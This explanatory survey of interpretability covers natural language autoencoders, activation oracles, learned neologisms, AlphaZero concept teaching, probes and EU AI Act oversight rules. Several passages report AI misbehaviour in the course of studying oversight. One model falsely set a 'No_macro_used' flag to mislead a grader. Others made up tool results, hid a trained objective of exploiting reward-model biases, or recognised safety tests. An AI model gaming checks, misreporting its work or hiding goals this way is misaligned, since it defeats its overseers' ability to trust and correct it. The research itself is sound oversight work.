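A more informative test is to pick a property that is easy to state and check whether the activation contains it. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and used runs without the hint to establish whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear classifier could partly predict this from the activation, with AUCs on two sets of questions of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma-3-12B. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.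 Ordinary English can express the hint's influence, as in "The model chose D because a professor suggested it", so a lack of words does not explain the omission.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar test, in which a misleading mark pointed to a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method did not help. The paper suggests another interpretation, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. This result is compatible with Denamganaï's because the test used a different model and read the activation at the mark, whereas Denamganaï read it just before the answer, where the classifier did best out of nine positions.

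The same paper found that training can remove useful information from explanations. Explanations first got better at describing how the model had solved a mathematics problem, or when a book was written, then got worse even as reconstruction kept improving. Text that was more useful for reconstructing the activation probably replaced those descriptions. Other scores, such as how often explanations revealed a secret word that a model had learned to hide, kept rising for most of training. More training might therefore recover some missing information but lose other information.

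Showing that something cannot be said is harder, because a failed description may only mean that nobody has tried the right one. Researchers could look for two groups of activations that a classifier can separate using only the missing part. They would then mark each explanation with an arbitrary tag for its group, such as "type A" or "type B", and retrain the reconstructor. If the tags improved reconstruction but no ordinary description of the difference did, the reconstructor could use the information, and the obstacle would likely be a lack of words for it.

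### Can readers take the text at face value?

The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle use a code based on the choice or order of words. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so the information seems to lie mostly in the text's meaning. But a faithful paraphrase or translation preserves false claims along with true ones. A made-up detail that helps the reconstructor because it tends to accompany a certain kind of text will still help after the text is reworded or translated.

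False claims are common. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA, which show that 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that does not appear in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

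A reader can put somewhat more trust in claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, because these are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to settle individual cases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that invented details about the original text are easy to catch by checking that text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and nobody knows whether they are true more or less often than claims about the text.

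The result also depends on which layer the NLA reads. For a model with a deliberately hidden objective, explanations mentioned the objective when the NLA read a layer just before the middle, but mentioned only some of the resulting habits when it read a later one. For six of the models with a secret word, an NLA trained on a late layer revealed the word more often when given an activation from an early layer. An NLA that received 28 layers at once roughly matched or beat the standard version on most tests.

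The amount of text an explanation covers also matters, because a standard NLA describes one token position at a time. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes clerical tasks that a model could not complete because a tool was broken, and the model sometimes made up a result without saying so. Explanations of averaged activations revealed this more often as the average covered more tokens, until it extended beyond the made-up passage. Averaging made explanations less likely to reveal the secret words, which were apparent mainly at the start of the reply.

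### The price of readable language

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. Nothing in the loss favours English, and only a tiny fraction of possible token strings are English. A text of 100 tokens, each chosen freely from 100,000, could carry about 1,660 bits. An English text of the same length carries far fewer because grammar and meaning make many of its tokens predictable. With the same length limit, the best readable explanation can be no better than the best unrestricted one.

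The warm start and the penalty for changing style therefore give up some possible accuracy to keep the text readable. How much they give up is unclear. To measure it, researchers would have to compare NLAs that write readable text with NLAs that write garbled text, using the same length limit and amount of training. If the garbled text allowed much better reconstruction, English would be a serious limit, but a longer English text might still express the extra information.

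Even with these safeguards, writing quality declined steadily during training. Some of this decline seems avoidable. The reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error, and informal experiments without the logarithm produced much better writing at the same FVE, although training was slower.

Training a verbalizer to avoid false claims can also make its explanations vaguer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that penalising false claims throughout training reduced them mainly by making the verbalizer vague. For example, it described a notice about a university's Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones only in a short final phase made the explanations more accurate and just slightly vaguer.

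### Asking about an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about another model's activations. Its training includes answering questions with known answers and predicting the text around an activation. In one demonstration, a model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named the word from the model's activations.

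A question can direct the oracle to a small signal that an NLA would probably omit. In the example where the topic accounts for 99.5% of the variance, a researcher could ask whether the answer is wrong. But the question also hints at what sort of answer would be plausible. In a case studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude answered an English message in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. These unprompted mentions are better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian.

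Simple rephrasings of a question also changed the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles by up to ten percentage points. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle reading the tokens just before a model's reply could hardly predict whether the model would answer A or B (AUC 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing). When asked how a model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle made up numbers.

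### Do the descriptions reveal more than the input?

An oracle may also answer correctly without using any information about how the model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If so, a researcher could have given the text to any language model and asked the same question.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two earlier methods of turning activations into text. The questions asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the model given only the input text and the question. With another model, the input text alone did better, 68% to 61%. The researchers also trained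 a model to rebuild the input from the activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as the better method's on most of the six kinds of question.

They then trained a model on facts about invented people that the model describing its activations had not learned. When the people's names and attributes were also invented, neither method ever gave a correct answer. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model had learned the facts. It still gave the "correct" answers 12% to 50% of the time, presenting facts from its own training as if they came from the other model's activations.

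An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two usually contain the same knowledge. This reduces errors caused by missing knowledge, but makes it hard to tell whether the knowledge in an explanation came from the model or the verbalizer. This distinction matters most when the model has been retrained since the NLA was built. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly retrained versions of the original model. But light retraining may change only a small part of each activation, so an NLA could keep nearly all its FVE and still miss what changed.

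Denamganaï measured how much NLA explanations preserve of the input. A language model wrote short true accounts of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, and up to eight false versions of each with one or two facts changed. A second language model then tried to pick the true account, using either the NLA's explanation or the conversation itself. Scores run from 0%, the result when the second model was given the wrong explanation or conversation, to 100%, a perfect result. For Qwen, the explanations scored 12% and the conversations nearly 100%. For Gemma-3-12B, the explanations scored 26%. An activation oracle for Gemma scored 19%, but it was only asked to describe the text, which is not how researchers usually use oracles.

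The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. With Qwen's explanations, the judge ranked the right conversation's account above those of other conversations 86% of the time. The activation may not have contained some of the missing detail, since each explanation covered only one position near the end of a conversation. A linear classifier applied directly to the activation also scored only 17% on the altered facts.

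When the input settles a fact, an explanation cannot contain more information about that fact than the input does, but it can make the information easier to use. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B estimated a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it did better from NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than from the text itself, so the explanations had brought out something that the model represented but did not report when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better from the text alone. An auditor could have learned more by showing Opus the text, but an auditor studying the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use.

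## Can people learn concepts they have no words for?

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words that people already have. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that this vocabulary is too small. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that seem shared may differ in detail. A neuron that tracks whether a text is positive, for instance, probably doesn't track exactly what people mean by sentiment. A new name for it would discourage researchers from assuming that it does.

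Their example of a concept that only a machine has comes from Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol and surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game, which it went on to win. If a general pattern in the position led AlphaGo to the move, players had no name for that pattern.

### Training a new word

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for every token in its vocabulary. To add a word, researchers add one embedding, e, and train only that. They write prompts x that contain the new word, and pair each with an answer y⁺ that shows the intended concept and an answer y⁻ that does not. Training then looks for

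the e that minimises the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where the loss L is small when the model favours y⁺ over y⁻. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt does not contain the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with three words on Gemma, an open Google model. One replaced "ensure" in instructions about length, such as a request for 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. Another word, which stood for diversity, made Gemma's guesses of a secret number from 1 to 9 much more varied. Without it, Gemma mostly guesses 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses include the number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time.

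These two words convey human concepts to the model. The third, for quality, was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite, so the word had some of the intended effect on the model. The experiment did not test whether people could learn Gemma's concept of quality from such answers.

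### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, using only examples of each concept, without definitions. When they asked Gemma to describe the words, it described the one for wrong answers as meaning a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers.

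To check a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word. They scored how far this moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) towards fully matching the training examples (100%). The trained words averaged 92%. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, averaged 83%. Gemma's first one-word synonym averaged 25%.

Some synonyms worked although they make little sense to people. The researchers call these *machine-only synonyms*. For example, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

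Part of this oddness may come from where training started. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for flattery began as a copy of the one for "single" and produced "unique" and "unrivaled". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that handles images and text. When asked about learned tokens, the model usually treated them as the token they had started from, which was a space. A less direct procedure produced a description that scored 12.5 on a test of finding objects in images, only slightly above the 12.2 that the same procedure scored without the learned tokens.

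A description can also pass the test but mislead readers. The long description of the word for wrong answers called for random words or strings of characters, answers cut short, or refusals to engage. It scored 127%, compared with 103% for the trained word. A reader would expect the trained word to produce gibberish, but the test measured only how wrong the answers were, so the results cannot show whether it does.

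It is unclear why models can describe these words. Hu and colleagues suggest that training may find a new meaningful input, which the model then translates into English. Alternatively, learning a behaviour may make the model better at describing it. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that nobody has worked out when to expect such descriptions. It also raises the question of whether they become less likely for concepts that depend less on particular words, which are the concepts people would most need described.

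### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people a machine's concepts without naming them. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that could explain its plans.

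AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with one it rated lower. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of each, they looked for the vector v that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the inferior one at every step, and keeping ‖v‖₁ small sets most of v's entries to zero. A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities, so the optimization also needs a margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used several inferior continuations, branching off at different moves, to make v more likely to capture a single idea.

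To favour advanced ideas, the researchers had chosen positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. They then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. This student chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that exemplified a concept. It then trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

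The last filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted basic patterns from AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on games between human grandmasters. They then rebuilt each v from k patterns of either kind:

novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero patterns

They kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. A positive score means a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a human player could still have had the idea before.

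In the example position for one surviving concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

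Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw labels for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
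|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises, three zeros and two falls, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported error implies. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight rises to two falls would happen about 11% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

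The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved from practice, or because AlphaZero's solutions led them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group, like the one suggested for the training with retinal images, could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions for the same length of time.

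The researchers did make this comparison with the student network. It learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions, so the examples contained something specific to the concept. But the examples also improved its moves in random positions more than training on random positions did. So some of what the network learned was general, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

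The players may also have learned to recognise a type of position without grasping the idea behind it. Someone who had noticed that AlphaZero often provokes pawn moves might find the bishop move without seeing the queen sacrifice. Researchers could test for this with positions that look like the examples but where AlphaZero's usual manoeuvre is a mistake, and with positions that look different but call for the same idea. A player who had learned only what the positions look like would do badly on both.

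Writing such a test would be hard because even the researchers struggle to say what unites a concept's examples. In another puzzle for the bishop concept, White prepares to push a pawn that shelters White's king. Schut and colleagues admit that the link between the two puzzles is not immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles before seeing the examples and 2 of 4 afterward, so the examples may have taught something that nobody could put into words.

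### Would a long description do?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that inventing words is useful even if a long description in existing words could express the same concept, because long descriptions are unwieldy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

The experiments partly support the objection, because long descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained words and much better than single synonyms. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions on Mistral 7B. For short answers, the word scored 95.5% and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word scored 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. But people could already describe all these concepts, so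 the results are weak evidence about concepts that have no description.

A long description can make a model less likely to follow other instructions, though. *Concept Tokens* (2026) taught a model about recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in corrected form. Putting all the definitions into the prompt produced more recasting than a new word did, but the model then often ignored other instructions, such as one to ask a follow-up question.

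Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to translate learned embeddings into text. Each set of embeddings had taught a model one task, and the text kept an average of 32% of the embeddings' performance. For a task with five types of drug, the translation named four, missed "antipyretic" and added "antiseptic". This is weak evidence that English is inadequate, because people had already described the tasks in English and the translator failed to recover those descriptions.

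The argument for new words so far is therefore mostly that they are convenient. That convenience depends on the words combining well, and they don't always. When Park and colleagues used their two words together, the child-friendliness score fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) explicitly aims to make words for different skills work together even when researchers train them separately.

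### Will the gap close as models improve?

The other objection is that models will share human concepts as they improve, since they have already gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing good poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models that surpass people will have concepts people lack, so the gap should widen.

Chess offers evidence for both views. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. A strong player apparently needs many of the same ideas however it learns. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a grandmaster-level model and identified human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.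 The deeper layers may use concepts people lack, or they may just discard information the model no longer needs to choose a move.

The two views are also compatible, because a better model can share more concepts with people and still have more concepts that people lack. Growing overlap therefore does not show that the gap is closing. People found the features of newer vision models no easier to understand than those of older ones, which gives little reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

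### Using a word without being able to define it

One new word in Hewitt and colleagues' later experiments stands for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under Gemini, a stronger model than Gemma. People have no ordinary word for this property and would struggle to describe it. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when users asked for one with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Users could also combine the word with a request for a short answer. Combining it with a request for more numbers worked less well, and only 24% of those answers were more probable than the reference.

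A user can therefore control the property and check the result without understanding it. Training taught the model the word, but people cannot read the embedding that stores its meaning. They still have to learn the meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did, or from a description that may be wrong.

The word does make examples easy to produce. Researchers could use answers written with and without it as the two piles in the sorting task described earlier. If people could not sort new answers, the word would change the model's answers in ways they could not predict. Gemma's own notion of quality shows how such a word can surprise its users. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in Gemma's sense, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. They could explain the refusal afterwards, because refusals often received Gemma's lowest scores, but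 the word "good" would not have led anyone to expect it.

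## What do overseers lose when a feature cannot be explained to them?

With Gemma's new word for answers that Gemini finds probable, users could control a property they could not describe. Auditors, safety teams and regulators are in a similar position with many features. They can often detect a feature without a description, and sometimes remove it, but they lose other things that matter for oversight.

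### Four losses

An audit report can list only what the auditors found and could put into words. No tool reliably helped people find the styles planted in an image classifier. A report on that network might have listed the fork and the doughnut but not the jaguar spots, and readers would not have known that anything was missing. Auditors can partly correct for this by publishing how much they could not explain, such as the share of features whose labels failed a prediction test. Readers would still not know whether the unexplained features included the dangerous ones.

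A plausible but wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, because a missing label gives the auditor a reason to keep looking. For example, if a feature that responds to politely worded threats were labeled "formal letters", an auditor checking for coercion would skip it. In one study, people were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them less accurately than any other model's.

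Overseers also lose the ability to predict when a feature will act on new inputs. The bird classifiers' explanations showed matching heads and wings, so nobody who relied on them would have expected the classifiers to do badly on uncompressed photographs. Without a description of the feature, it is hard to follow the cautious policy of trusting a system only on inputs like those in its tests, because overseers need to know which inputs are alike in the ways that affect the model's output.

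People affected by a decision lose the chance to contest it. Someone refused a loan because of a low income can dispute that reason with a payslip. A patient whose diagnosis depended on the signal that networks use to predict race from X-rays would have nothing to dispute, because radiologists cannot see the signal either. Evidence that the system is unfair on average would not show that it was wrong about this patient.

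These losses do not always occur together. For example, auditors can name and report a feature for JPEG compression even though people cannot check it by eye.

### Catching a feature nobody can describe

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations using examples with known answers, such as transcripts labelled by whether the model cheated. The probe produces a score without anyone having to describe the direction it uses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes built to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The paper finds a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and reports that the probes can detect it in real time.

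When bad behaviour is rare, even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and a probe catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. It produces 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The table shows how this share depends on the number of bad transcripts.

| Bad transcripts in 10,000 | Correct flags (average) | False flags (average) | Share of flags that are right |
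|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

The probe still saves a lot of work. Reading the 590 flagged transcripts in the middle row would take 98 hours at ten minutes each, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000. But without a description, a reviewer can sort the flags only by reading the transcripts.

A description can direct a reviewer to the relevant line of code. In one training transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) although its instructions forbade macros, and it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA explanations described setting this variable as a trick to mislead a grader. A reviewer with only a probe's score would have had to spot the contradiction in the code without that description.

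Fewer false alarms would also help. If the probe wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless transcripts, about 66% of its flags would be right. Requiring two probes to agree would raise the share of correct flags from 16% to 78% if their mistakes were independent, but it would miss about five more bad transcripts. However, probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, a second probe adds little.

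A more basic limitation is that somebody has to recognise the bad behaviour before overseers can train a probe to detect it. They can train it without a description of the feature, but they need some way of telling bad transcripts from good ones. If nobody suspected a planted style, they would have no labelled examples to train the probe on.

One way around this is to choose detectors that people can interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons using their effects on the output, the examples that activated them most strongly, and automatic descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An overseer might therefore use a trained classifier to flag harmful text and the neurons to help interpret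 the flags.

### Removing a feature and testing the result

Researchers can also remove a direction without knowing what it means, which they call *ablation*. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 2) has a score of 4. Subtracting 4 times the direction leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has a score of 0.

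Without a description of a feature, nobody can predict what else will change when researchers remove its direction from the model's activations, because that direction may also contribute to harmless behaviour. If the feature is distributed, it may also survive in the remaining directions. Researchers can train a new probe on the edited activations to see whether the information is still there, then test how the model behaves.

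Behavioural tests alone can make the removal of knowledge look more successful than it was. Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An ordinary quiz cannot distinguish the two, because the model fails to answer either way.

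Behavioural tests have the advantage of requiring neither a description of the feature nor access to the model's internals. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. But if no test photograph has the texture of jaguar spots, testers learn nothing about how the model responds to it.

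A language model that recognises a safety test may act differently in real use. To look for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA explanations at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports such references in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned the possibility of a test in them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

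These percentages are useful mainly for comparison. They tended to fall when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and they rose when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA method found fewer cases than Claude's written reasoning revealed. Even a rough measure helps overseers judge how much to trust a good test result, which they can't judge from the result alone.

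### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Descriptions can also help overseers find the cause of a behavior. A probe might have detected Claude's Russian reply to an English message, but the NLA explanations suggested that Claude represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer.

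Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested how well NLAs help with a complete audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

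The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could question the target model and, depending on the experiment, use an SAE or an NLA, or search the training data. They had to find as many odd behaviours as possible, along with the root cause. To succeed, an agent had to show that the target encoded knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

The SAE led agents to features for single quirks, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that linked them. It did not reliably improve success rates in any version of the experiment. A typical successful agent with an NLA first got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The NLA did not significantly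 increase the number of quirks that agents found.

This result suggests that free text can connect facts that separate labels do not, but even with the NLA, agents failed in more than five out of six attempts. The comparison also favored the NLA. The researchers trained both tools on general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the target model, which had already learned from the invented documents. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents, so the SAE's failure here may reflect its training data more than its format.

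The idea the agents had to find is also easy to put into English. The experiment shows that a tool can miss such an idea, but it does not test what happens when a model's motive has no good description.

Agents that could search only the collection containing the invented documents did not need to look inside the model. They often found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further advantage. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the data from later stages of training. An overseer who can get the right data may learn more from it than from any explanation of activations.

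Compute also limits how much of a model's processing an NLA can explain. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining every position becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which positions to examine, and a probe could help by flagging a few for the NLA to describe.

### How much explanation is enough?

Several researchers now aim for explanations that solve particular problems instead of a complete account of a network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly, measuring its progress with experiments.

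Anthropic's team made a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to break models into understandable parts and describe how they produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is focusing on monitoring misbehaviour that models do not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

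Written reasoning may become a less reliable guide for overseers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Lindsey, these changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Such monitors could catch some of what the text leaves out.

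This programme still needs descriptions. Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate incidents and explain their causes to the public. A probe could help stop a model during a cyberattack, but the owner of the attacked computers could not learn from its score why the model had acted that way.

Other researchers think it is too early to give up on a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for neurons with several unrelated functions. He attributes much of the apparent confusion in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) to flaws in its design and to weak tools. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

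If this holds up, auditors would have far fewer unlabelled features to worry about. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and a neuron that looks easy to interpret may still fail a prediction test, as the one that seemed to detect dogs' heads did. Even accurate descriptions of single neurons would not be enough to reveal distributed features, such as the weekday circle.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by building understandable models from the start. She argued in 2019 that a separate explanation cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users do not know which cases those are. For high-stakes decisions, she proposed that nobody deploy an opaque model if an understandable one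 performs equally well.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Defendants could apply these rules by hand and challenge an error in their criminal record, which would restore much of their ability to contest a decision.

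This argument is strongest where the inputs already have meaning, as a person's age does and a pixel does not. Rudin helped develop ProtoPNet, the design of the bird classifiers that came to depend on compression traces, so understanding a model's structure does not guarantee understanding its features. Nobody has yet built an understandable model with abilities similar to those of general-purpose language models, so Rudin's rule would either leave these models in use or require people to do without them.

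### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives overseers and affected people different rights. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system.

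None of this explicitly requires explaining the features inside a model. Thorough testing, a good alarm and a way to stop the system could satisfy much of the article. People's confidence about DINOv2's features suggests that guarding against overreliance may be harder.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, education and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

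It is unclear how far into the model such an explanation must go. A bank could explain that it refused a loan because the applicant's score was too low. That may be true, but it would not help the applicant challenge the score. If the article requires the reasons behind the score, the bank may have to describe features that nobody can put into words.

A 2026 amendment postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the human-oversight duties for Annex III systems are otherwise unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary that considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems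 excessive, argues that the amendment mostly provided more time.

The starting date of Article 86 is less certain. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and European Parliament Research lists no separate date for it, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 may apply. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

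Technical standards could eventually clarify what adequate oversight involves, because under the Act, systems that meet the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Even when all the rules apply, Article 86 will probably not help the patient with the chest X-ray. An X-ray classifier would normally count as high-risk because it belongs to a regulated medical product, not because Annex III lists it. The oversight duties would then apply from August 2028, but the patient would need a right to an explanation from some other law.
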